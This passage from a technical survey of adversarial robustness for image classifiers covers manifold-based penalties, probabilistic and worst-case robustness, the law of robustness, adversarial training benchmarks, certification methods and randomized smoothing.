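\nu&\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\nu+\eta_\nu\Big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\tau\Big)\Big),\\
\lambda_i&\leftarrow\lambda_i+\eta_\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x_i)\rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The algorithm then replaces the λ_i with the closest set of nonnegative weights that average 1. Unlabeled points have weights too. The multiplier ν grows while the training loss is above the target, so the user chooses a target loss instead of a penalty strength.

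Since M is unknown, Cerviño and colleagues estimate the gradient at x_i from nearby samples, as the largest value of |f(x_i) − f(z)| divided by the distance between x_i and z. For the step on θ they can either use these estimates or replace the integral with a reweighted graph Laplacian:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i\,f(x_i)\cdot\frac1n\sum_jW_{ij}\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big).$$

Here W_ij is a Gaussian weight, rescaled to correct for uneven density. The sum provably approaches the integral as the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks, provided that the points are drawn in proportion to λ. If the points come from the data distribution instead, multiplying by λ_i is not enough, because the sum may no longer be a sum of squares and so can be negative, which makes no sense for a penalty. For example, two points with outputs 1 and 2, weights λ of 2 and 0, and W₁₂ = 1 give a double sum of 2 × 1 × (1 −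 2) = −2.

The proof also requires λ to stay above a positive constant and to vary smoothly. But at the solution, λ is zero wherever the gradient is below its maximum. Cerviño and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions on λ may be hard to meet in practice. The version that uses estimated gradients avoids these conditions but needs more computation.

### What the propositions guarantee

The dual problem need not have the same value as the original one, because the constraints are not convex in the network's weights. Cerviño and colleagues bound the difference under five assumptions:

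- The loss is convex, bounded and Lipschitz.
- The networks are flexible enough to approximate any mixture of their own functions, in both value and gradient.
- The gradients are regular, with a constant G.
- Sample averages approach their true values at the same rate for all the networks.
- Some network has an expected loss below the target by a fixed margin.

With high probability, at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers then has an expected loss close to τ or lower. Its largest squared gradient, over all of M and not just the sample, satisfies

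$$\max_{x\in\mathcal M}\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x)\rVert^2\;\le\;\rho^*+\text{approximation error}+\text{sampling error}+\hat\nu\,\Big|\tfrac1n\sum_i\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\tau\Big| ,$$

where ρ* is the best achievable value. This is the kind of bound that average energy cannot give, but it applies only if training finds the right global minimiser of a nonconvex function, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

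The assumption about gradients is also a problem. As printed, it limits the difference between two networks' gradients at a point to G times the difference between their outputs there. Two networks with the same output at a point would then need the same gradient there, but even two straight lines can cross with different slopes. The step from the sample to the whole of M relies instead on each network's gradient being G-Lipschitz. This is a more natural property, but in practice it rules out ReLU networks.

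Even when G is finite, the sampling error includes G times the largest distance from any point of M to its nearest sample, and in high dimensions that distance shrinks very slowly as the sample size grows. The method assigns weights λ_i only at the samples, so it cannot put weight on a spike that contains none. It would almost certainly miss the narrow cones described earlier too.

### Experiments with two moons and robots

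On the two-moons dataset, with one labeled and 200 unlabeled points per class, the reweighted penalty tolerates a faulty graph better than the ordinary one. At the narrowest bandwidth, no link joins the two moons, and both methods classify every point correctly. At the next bandwidth, two links join the moons, and the ordinary method makes errors. The reweighted method still classifies every point correctly with 217 such links but fails at 251. Cerviño and colleagues report only one strength for the ordinary penalty, so it is unclear how much tuning would have helped.

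They also tested the method on three control problems. For a ground robot, a network predicts the error of a physical model of the robot's motion on grass or pavement. For a quadrotor, a network trained on one 12-second flight and tested on another predicts the next position and velocity. In a simulated navigation task, a network steers from 100 random starting points to a goal without hitting obstacles. The ambient penalty is weight decay.

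| Task | No penalty | Weight decay | Ordinary manifold penalty | Reweighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on grass, error | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Robot on pavement, error | 0.0120 | 0.0065 | 0.0045 | 0.0032 |
| Quadrotor, error | 0.00666 | 0.00734 | 0.00625 | 0.00237 |
| Navigation, successes out of 100 | 85 | 66 | 77 | 94 |

The reweighted penalty performs best in every row. The robot results rest on only 25 test samples for grass and 24 for pavement, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The navigation task best illustrates the mechanism, because the right direction of travel changes sharply at the corners of obstacles, where the weights are largest. The ordinary penalty smooths the turns too much and does worse than no penalty.

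These experiments are evidence of better prediction on ordinary inputs, but none of them tests robustness to an attacker. Neither the paper nor its appendices report accuracy under attack, or even the largest gradient of the trained networks, which is the quantity the method is designed to reduce.

### What a bound along the manifold leaves out

If the bound held exactly and the sign of f gave the predicted class, an attacker moving along M would have to travel at least |f(x)|/√ρ to change the class. But ε limits the straight-line distance, which can be much shorter than the distance along M. Where two folds of M pass close to each other, points on different folds may lie within ε of each other and have completely different outputs.

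The bound also doesn't cover directions normal to the manifold, so reweighting the points does not push training to reduce a term like Kx₂ in the earlier example.

### Raising the power of the gradient

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, approach the largest gradient through a sequence of averages. They minimise

$$\Big(\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^p\,d\mu(x)\Big)^{1/p}$$

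while keeping the expected loss within a fixed margin of its best value. They prove that, as p grows, the minimum approaches the smallest Lipschitz constant achievable at that loss, and that the minimising functions converge too. The theorem assumes that the data have a density on a convex region of the input space. The gradient therefore covers all D directions, but the data cannot lie on a thin surface.

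The rarer the steep points are, the larger p must be. If the gradient has length g on a share s of the data and is zero elsewhere, the formula gives g·s^(1/p). In the example with cones, g is 1,000 and s is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The result is less than two millionths at p = 2 and about 18 at p = 10, and it reaches half of the true maximum only when p is about 58. These figures are for the exact integral, not for an estimate from samples.

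Krishnan and colleagues also anticipated the reweighting. In the first half of their paper, they minimise the loss with the gradient limited to a fixed α everywhere. The solution satisfies an equation with a weighted Laplacian, whose weight is the Lagrange multiplier for the gradient constraint. This term smooths f only where the gradient has reached α. Cerviño and colleagues apply this idea on the data manifold and minimise the limit itself.

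The numerical version works on a graph. For handwritten digits, Krishnan and colleagues linked each of 5,000 representative images to its five nearest neighbours and solved for one output per image. As theory predicts, a tighter Lipschitz bound made the outputs less sensitive to perturbations but lowered accuracy. A test image receives the output of its nearest representative, so the classifier is a step function over the input space. The bound therefore holds between linked representatives but not between arbitrary images.

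### Between random and worst-case perturbations

Another group of methods leaves the gradient alone and changes how the loss counts perturbations within each ball. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measure the loss at x by

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where δ is a random perturbation. At q = 1 this is the average loss under random perturbations, and as q goes to infinity it approaches the worst loss in the ball. Values in between give more weight to perturbations with high loss.

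Simple random sampling gives a poor estimate for large q because it rarely finds the few perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead draw perturbations with probability proportional to ℓ^t, raising t in equal steps from 0 to q, and take the geometric mean of the resulting losses. This works because the derivative of log E[ℓ^t] with respect to t is the average of log ℓ under that distribution. Integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of E[ℓ^q]^(1/q), the quantity being estimated. The sampler follows the gradient of the loss and needs many network evaluations per image, so it is more practical for testing than for training.

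In high dimensions, the averaged penalty can stay close to the average case even when q is large. The linear function from the previous section has 3,072 weights of equal size. When the change in its output is measured at random corners of the ℓ∞ ball, the formula gives 1/55 (1.8%) of the worst change at q = 2 and about 11% at q = 100. To reach half of the worst change, q must be roughly 2,400.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, let the user ignore a chosen share s of the perturbations. An input counts as robust if the classifier is correct on at least a share 1 − s of the ball. For training they use a smoother quantity, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share s:

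$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{a}\;\Big\{a+\frac1s\,\mathbb E_\delta\big[\max\big(0,\;\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-a\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

With 100 sampled perturbations and s = 0.05, this is the mean of the five highest losses. Finding the value of *a* is a convex problem even for a deep network, but finding the worst perturbation is not.

Robey and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, the extra error from this kind of robustness, compared with the best ordinary classifier, shrinks like 1/√D for any fixed s above zero. It does not shrink at s = 0. The difference arises because a random point in a high-dimensional ball is almost never far from the centre in any one chosen direction. With D = 3,072 and s = 1%, the classifier only has to withstand a shift of about 4% of ε in its most sensitive direction. Reducing s to one in a million raises this to only about 9%, while an attacker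 can shift the input by the full ε in that direction.

Their CIFAR-10 results show the same gap. The table gives percentages at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and the third column is the share of images classified correctly on at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Unaltered images | Correct on 99% of perturbations | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Rice and colleagues' loss | 85.07 | 74.76 | 3.24 |
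| CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |

At the settings in the table, CVaR training gives the best protection against random perturbations and loses little accuracy, but its accuracy under attack is no better than that of ordinary training. Robey and colleagues describe the method as a bridge between the average and the worst case, and in a separate test accuracy under attack did rise as they reduced s.

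Later work treats robustness to most perturbations as a separate goal. *PRBench*, a 2025 benchmark for this kind of robustness, compares training on random noise with PGD training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that random perturbations give almost no worst-case robustness and that CVaR methods have also had difficulty providing it. It searches for high-loss perturbations using Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise.

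### The price of a bound everywhere

A small Lipschitz constant may require a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with P adjustable parameters fitted to n examples in D dimensions. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
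- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant Λ is almost constant on most of the data: it differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−Dt²/(2cΛ²)), for a fixed c.
- The labels are noisy. Their variance σ² for a given input, averaged over inputs, is above zero.

With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a fixed amount then has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

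$$\sqrt{\frac{nD}{P}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow takes about nD.

To see why, suppose the labels are random ±1 values and f has to match them all. Isoperimetry keeps f close to its mean on most inputs, so f reaches at least one of the two labels with probability only about e^(−D/Λ²). For n independent examples, the chance that f fits them all is about e^(−nD/Λ²). A class with P parameters contains roughly e^P noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, P must be at least about nD/Λ², which rearranges to the bound above. Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. When the inputs are far apart, a sum of smooth bumps, one per example, can fit any labels while keeping its Lipschitz constant bounded, and it needs n(D + 1) parameters.

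Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels while its mean squared gradient is exponentially small. A small mean squared gradient therefore does not rule out that a small network has memorised noise, whereas a low Lipschitz constant does.

For CIFAR-10, nD is 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁸. If we ignore the constants in the theorem, a network with ten million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 3.9. This does not rule out robustness at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The theorem's standard examples have inputs of length about 1, while CIFAR-10 images lie about 14 from their mean, so this radius is about 0.036 on the theorem's scale. A function with Lipschitz constant 3.9 can change by at most 0.14 over that distance, which is much less than the gap of 2 between labels of ±1.

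The relevant dimension may also be much smaller than D. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the law holds with d in place of D if M is curved strongly enough (its Ricci curvature is at least proportional to d). With d = 26, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for CIFAR-10, nd is 1.3 million, so a network with ten million parameters is large enough. However, a manifold that is small relative to the scale of the theorem behaves as if it had more dimensions, so d alone does not determine how large the network must be.

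Bubeck and Sellke call their application to real data highly speculative. For handwritten digits, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that a robust network needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, assuming an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the dimension, 43, would give only about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, which is within the size range of the robustly trained networks that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

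Two recent papers continue this work. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies networks whose parameters can be any size, a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) studies inputs with a concave log-density, such as Gaussian inputs.

The condition on noise affects the choice of τ, the target loss in Cerviño and colleagues' problem. With squared loss, no function has an expected loss below the noise level σ², so a target below σ² cannot be met on new data. The network can still meet it on the training set by memorising the noise, but the law then implies a large Lipschitz constant unless the network is very large. If the target is at or above σ², the law sets no minimum for the constant. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can also avoid this minimum, because the network never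 fits the noise.

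## What does a guarantee around a single input require?

To guarantee stability at an input x, a method must account for the worst point in the ball around x. The graph penalty compares x with other data points, and Jin and Rinard's revised penalty compares two random corners of the ball. Several methods make a similar comparison but search for the neighbour whose output differs most from the output at x.

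### Choosing the worst neighbour

Lee, Choi and Yoon (2015), in *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks Using Adversarial Examples*, adapted manifold regularization in this way. They were concerned that even the nearest training images have little in common in high dimensions, so they create a neighbour for each image. They move x_i a distance β in the direction that raises the classification loss L fastest, then penalize the change in the last hidden layer a:

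$$x_i'=x_i+\beta\,\frac{\nabla_xL(x_i,y_i)}{\lVert\nabla_xL(x_i,y_i)\rVert},\qquad \frac{\lambda_m}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert a(x_i)-a(x_i')\rVert^2 .$$

Here λ_m sets the strength of the penalty, which has the form of a graph penalty where each image has one neighbour, with weight 1. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the same network reached 89.10% accuracy with dropout alone, and 89.84% with dropout plus either this penalty or an early form of adversarial training. These figures don't measure stability. A single gradient step finds the worst neighbour only if the loss is nearly linear over the distance β.

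Virtual adversarial training finds the neighbour without using the label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, use only the model's own class probabilities p(x), so unlabeled images can contribute, as they do in manifold regularization. The penalty at x is

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

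The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Its gradient at r = 0 is therefore zero and can't be used to find the worst direction. For small r, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. To approximate this eigenvector, the method starts from a random direction v, takes a tiny step along v and computes the gradient there. This gradient is nearly proportional to Hv, which lies closer to the worst direction than v does.

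A random step of length ε gives an average divergence of ε² trace(H)/(2D), while the worst step of that length gives ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of H. With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so the largest is at least trace(H)/9. For CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, the worst step therefore gives at least 3,072/9 ≈ 341 times the average divergence of a random step under this approximation.

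### Separating accuracy from stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the errors themselves. They divide the robust error, the share of inputs at which an attack can succeed, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Jin and Rinard later used the same split between accuracy and stability.

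The two parts can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between neighbouring stretches of length ε. A classifier that follows the classes exactly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because every input is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

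Their training method, TRADES, minimises a smooth substitute for both parts. For a binary classifier with labels y = ±1, the objective is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where φ is a decreasing loss such as the hinge loss. The second term is large if some x′ in the ball has a score of the opposite sign to f(x). A smaller λ puts more weight on stability. With several classes, TRADES replaces this term with the largest KL divergence between the probabilities at x and x′, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out. That makes it very similar to virtual adversarial training, but TRADES uses several steps of PGD to find x′.

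### An average of worst cases

These penalties average over training images, but they take the worst case within each ball before averaging, so a small average limits how many inputs can have a large worst case. Let m(x) be the most that the predicted class's lead over any other class can shrink within the ball around x. If m averages 0.1 over the data, Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of inputs have m(x) ≥ 1. Any other input is ε-stable if its predicted class leads by at least 1.

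Average energy gives no such result, because a few steep points can lie close to every input. In the example with 16¹⁰ cones, the energy is tiny, but the largest change in f within a ball of radius 0.1 is almost 1 at almost every input. The average of this largest change over all inputs is therefore also almost 1. Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs of the worst case near each one.

The difficulty is that the maximum has to be the true one. PGD and the other searches find only a lower estimate of it.

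### Adversarial training

Adversarial training drops the separate penalty and applies the classification loss to the worst perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging δ while the network stays fixed. The outer minimisation changes the network to reduce the loss at x + δ. If δ is the unique worst perturbation, the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ is the gradient of the loss at x + δ, so training doesn't need to differentiate through the search. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, with the usual ten PGD steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

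PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so training with it reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce this bound by making the network more stable or by masking its gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that later researchers found gradient masking in TRADES under certain settings.

Testing has the same weakness, and RobustBench has several examples in which even AutoAttack overestimated robustness. MeanSparse modifies a trained network so that it ignores small variations in its features. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leaderboard's top network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that computed gradients using a smoother substitute for the new operation then lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for the network it was built on.

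Even a perfect search would cover only the balls around training images. Robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training while the training loss continues to improve, a problem called robust overfitting.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was still Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a classifier that nearly matched that robust accuracy with 50 million synthetic images and was more accurate on unaltered images. Training the classifier's features to resemble those inside a diffusion model added 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

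The table shows how much the results have improved. The figures are percentages. Carmon and colleagues' 2019 network used additional unlabeled photographs, and the TRADES network was tested at a very slightly smaller radius.

| Network | Extra images | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon and colleagues | unlabeled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
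| Huang and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 points.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure, 76.63%, without adversarial training in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network consists of coupled oscillators that pull one another towards agreement, and they first train it to predict one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators start in random states, so the attack averages its gradients over 20 random starts. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that this test is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.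 RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness when classifying. Huang and colleagues explain that this is because attacks designed for a particular defence have often broken such defences. Habibi and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with attacks that do not use the network's gradients. The result is promising, but independent attacks are important because Jin and Rinard's network also seemed robust before AutoAttack cut its score to 1.35%.

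A score of 100% may not be a sensible goal at this radius. Three researchers on Bartoldson's team, along with GPT-4, examined the 2,629 altered test images that the team's network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled class, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The usual assumption that the correct class stays the same throughout the ball therefore fails for about 7% of the test images under attacks on this network. The team estimates human accuracy on the full set of altered images at about 90%, and its projections for adversarial training level off at about the same accuracy. Reaching 90% with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations.

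### Do more images fill in the manifold?

Unlabeled images can help because stability doesn't depend on the correct label. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, used it to label the others, and then trained a robust network on both sets. A wrong label harms the accuracy term in TRADES but doesn't enter the stability term, which compares only the network's outputs at x and x′.

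Jin and Rinard argue that learning a smooth function on the data manifold M should improve stability if samples covered M densely. As evidence, they point out that the four most robust networks in Croce and Hein's comparison all used a much larger set of unlabeled images.

Later results with synthetic images partly support this interpretation. The generators are often trained only on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so they add more samples from an approximation of the data distribution but no new photographs. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also found that training works better when the synthetic images match the real distribution more closely.

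More images help even after allowing for longer training. Huang and colleagues compare results in which a network trained for 400 passes with one million synthetic images reached 63.35%. Doubling the passes raised this only to 63.96%, while 20 million images and 2,400 passes gave 67.31%.

However, none of these data sets covers M densely at the scale of ε. Going from 50,000 images to 300 million only halves the spacing between samples at d = 13, and reduces it by 28% at d = 26. Adversarial training searches inside each ball, and extra images give it more balls to search. The extra images probably help by reducing robust overfitting, which doesn't require dense coverage.

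### Keeping the search near the manifold

Manifold-constrained adversarial training (MCAT) brings the data manifold into the search itself. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, designed it for data in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. They worry that attacks on rare classes drift into regions that contain no realistic examples. Their inner search therefore maximises

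$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,d_y\big(a(x+\delta)\big),$$

where a(x + δ) is the network's last hidden layer and d_y is the squared distance from it to a model of class y's features. A small generator, trained separately for each class, provides this model.

On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, this change alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6% overall and from 12.1% to 15.8% on the rare classes. The full method, which also spreads the classes evenly in the last layer, scored 34.6%, although a table in the appendix gives 31.5% for the same setting. The test attacks could leave the manifold, so the improvement is relevant to ordinary robustness.

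Xian and colleagues also state a theorem that the MCAT objective bounds the true worst-case loss, up to a term that shrinks as λ grows. The proof doesn't establish this because it adds the distance penalty, whereas the method subtracts it. Since the distance is never negative, subtracting it can only make the objective smaller than the true worst-case loss. The proof also dismisses perturbations far from the manifold because data are rare there, but an attacker can choose those perturbations. Consider the earlier function tanh(x₁) + Kx₂ with data on the line x₂ = 0. If the distance is measured in the input space, a strong penalty keeps the search on the line, so the steep slope K never affects the training loss.

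### Certificates from a local Lipschitz constant

A certificate replaces the search with an upper bound on the damage that any perturbation can do. Hein and Andriushchenko gave one based on gradients in 2017. Suppose the predicted class c leads class j by f_c(x) − f_j(x), and let Λ_j be the largest gradient length of f_c − f_j anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. Moving a distance r ≤ R can reduce the lead by at most Λ_j r. The predicted class therefore cannot change within any distance smaller than

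$$\min\Big(R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\Lambda_j}\Big).$$

If the lead is 2 and its local Lipschitz constant is 10, the certified radius is 2/10 = 0.2, provided the constant holds throughout a ball at least that large. If instead each score has a Lipschitz constant of 10, one score can fall while the other rises, so the lead can shrink at a rate of 20 and the radius is only 0.1. Xian and colleagues derive the second kind of certificate. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the gradient's length must be measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

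The hard part is finding Λ_j. The gradient at x may be too low, and so may the largest gradient at many sampled points. For a ReLU network, one safe upper bound comes from multiplying together the most that each layer's matrix can stretch a vector, since ReLU never increases distances. This bound tends to be very loose because the layers rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction. If each of ten layers stretches the relevant directions only half as much as its maximum, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large, and a true radius of 0.2 becomes a certified radius of about 0.0002.

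Training can make the constant smaller, for example by penalizing differences between the class scores' gradients at the training points. The penalty is averaged over those points, but the certificate remains valid because a separate calculation bounds the gradient over the whole ball. Fitting noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant may require a very large network, according to Bubeck and Sellke's law.

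### Interval bounds

Interval bounds follow the entire ℓ∞ ball through the network. At the input, each colour value lies between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. If a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs before the ReLU have

$$\text{midpoints } W\mu+b,\qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r ,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the inputs to the next layer. If the lower bound on f_c − f_j is positive for every other class j at the end, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer.

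This takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations, but the intervals don't capture how the units' values vary together. Suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and two units compute x + 1 and x + 0.5. Their difference is always 0.5. Their intervals are [0.9, 1.1] and [0.4, 0.6], so interval arithmetic only shows that the difference is between 0.3 and 0.7. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, and for an ordinarily trained deep network the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

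Certified training therefore includes the interval bounds in the loss, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. This limits what the network can learn. Jin and Rinard list an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network with 32.04% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, but only 49.49% accuracy on unaltered images.

The RobustBench network with 32.24% provable accuracy has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The top network's 73.71% has no comparable lower bound. But the certified network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. These certified results date from 2020 or earlier, but Huang and colleagues still note in 2026 that certified defences often need much more computation to classify an image or are less robust under attack than adversarially trained networks.

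### Exact verification

An exact verifier avoids the looseness by keeping the connections between units. If interval bounds show that a ReLU unit's input u lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the verifier introduces a variable s that is either 0 or 1 and describes the output v = max(0, u) by

$$v\ge0,\qquad v\ge u,\qquad v\le hs,\qquad v\le u-l(1-s).$$

These constraints force v = 0 if s = 0 and v = u if s = 1. The verifier then finds the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over the other classes for any input in the ball. A positive minimum proves stability, and if the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example.

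With k units of this kind there are up to 2^k combinations, so a few dozen units can produce billions. Good solvers rule out most combinations early, but they still can't handle large networks. A faster alternative lets s take any value between 0 and 1. The problem then becomes an ordinary linear program, which gives a valid but looser bound.

An earlier method that trained with PGD and also discouraged units from switching reached 20.27% on a network nearly identical to the one for which Jin and Rinard verified 21.04%.

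### Averaging the predictor

Randomized smoothing averages the predictor itself, which controls the worst case in a way that averaging a penalty doesn't. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved an exact ℓ2 guarantee for this method.

Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, however steep. For example, g(x) could be 1 where a classifier answers "cat" and 0 elsewhere. Its smoothed version is

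$$\hat g(x)=\mathbb E\,[\,g(x+\sigma z)\,],$$

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Moving x shifts the centre of the noise, and differentiating the Gaussian density gives

$$\nabla\hat g(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\,[\,g(x+\sigma z)\,z\,].$$

The slope in the direction of a unit vector v is therefore E[g(x + σz)(v·z)]/σ. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest if g is 1 wherever v·z is positive and 0 elsewhere. And v·z is a standard normal number, so

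$$v\cdot\nabla\hat g(x)\;\le\;\frac1\sigma\int_0^\infty t\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt\;=\;\frac1{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

This holds at every x and in every direction, including those normal to M, and requires no assumption about the network. With σ = 0.5, the slope is at most about 0.80.

Suppose the noisy copies of an image fall in class A with probability p_A = 0.9 and in class B with probability p_B = 0.1. The lead of 0.8 can shrink at a rate of at most 2 × 0.80, so the smoothed classifier's answer is stable within about 0.50. Cohen and colleagues' radius is larger because the slope can reach its maximum only where the probability is ½. If Φ is the normal distribution function, the same argument with the average of g fixed shows that Φ⁻¹(ĝ) has slope at most 1/σ. The transformed probabilities Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) therefore cannot meet within

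$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)=\frac{0.5}2\,(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64 .$$

The function with 16¹⁰ cones shows why smoothing works when the average energy fails. The original classifier is not stable at any input for ε = 0.1, but class B occupies only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the volume. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, almost no noisy copies land in class B, so the spikes don't change the majority vote and smoothing doesn't need to locate them. The exact probabilities give a certified radius of about 0.94.

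### The price of smoothing

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, which may be as unstable as before. It also needs a lot of noise. If 99% of noisy copies agree, the certified radius is 2.33σ. Gaussian noise with the same spread as random perturbations between −8/255 and 8/255 has σ ≈ 0.018, which gives a radius of only 0.042. Certifying the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would require σ ≈ 0.21, about a fifth of each colour value's range. This much noise hides image detail, which lowers accuracy, and the network has to learn to classify noisy images.

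Classification becomes slower too, because the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. If the network gives every noisy copy the same label, then with σ = 0.5 and an accepted 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75, and 100,000 copies can certify about 1.9. Unlike a certificate from interval bounds or exact verification, one from sampling is a proof only up to that chance of error.

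Gaussian smoothing is weakest against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√D, so the radius of 0.64 corresponds to only about 3/255 for CIFAR-10. Covering the standard ball of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, at least 99.975% of noisy copies would have to agree, and even if all of them did, certifying one image would take about 27,000 copies. The ℓ2 radius needed to cover a fixed ℓ∞ radius grows as √D, so the problem is worse for larger images.
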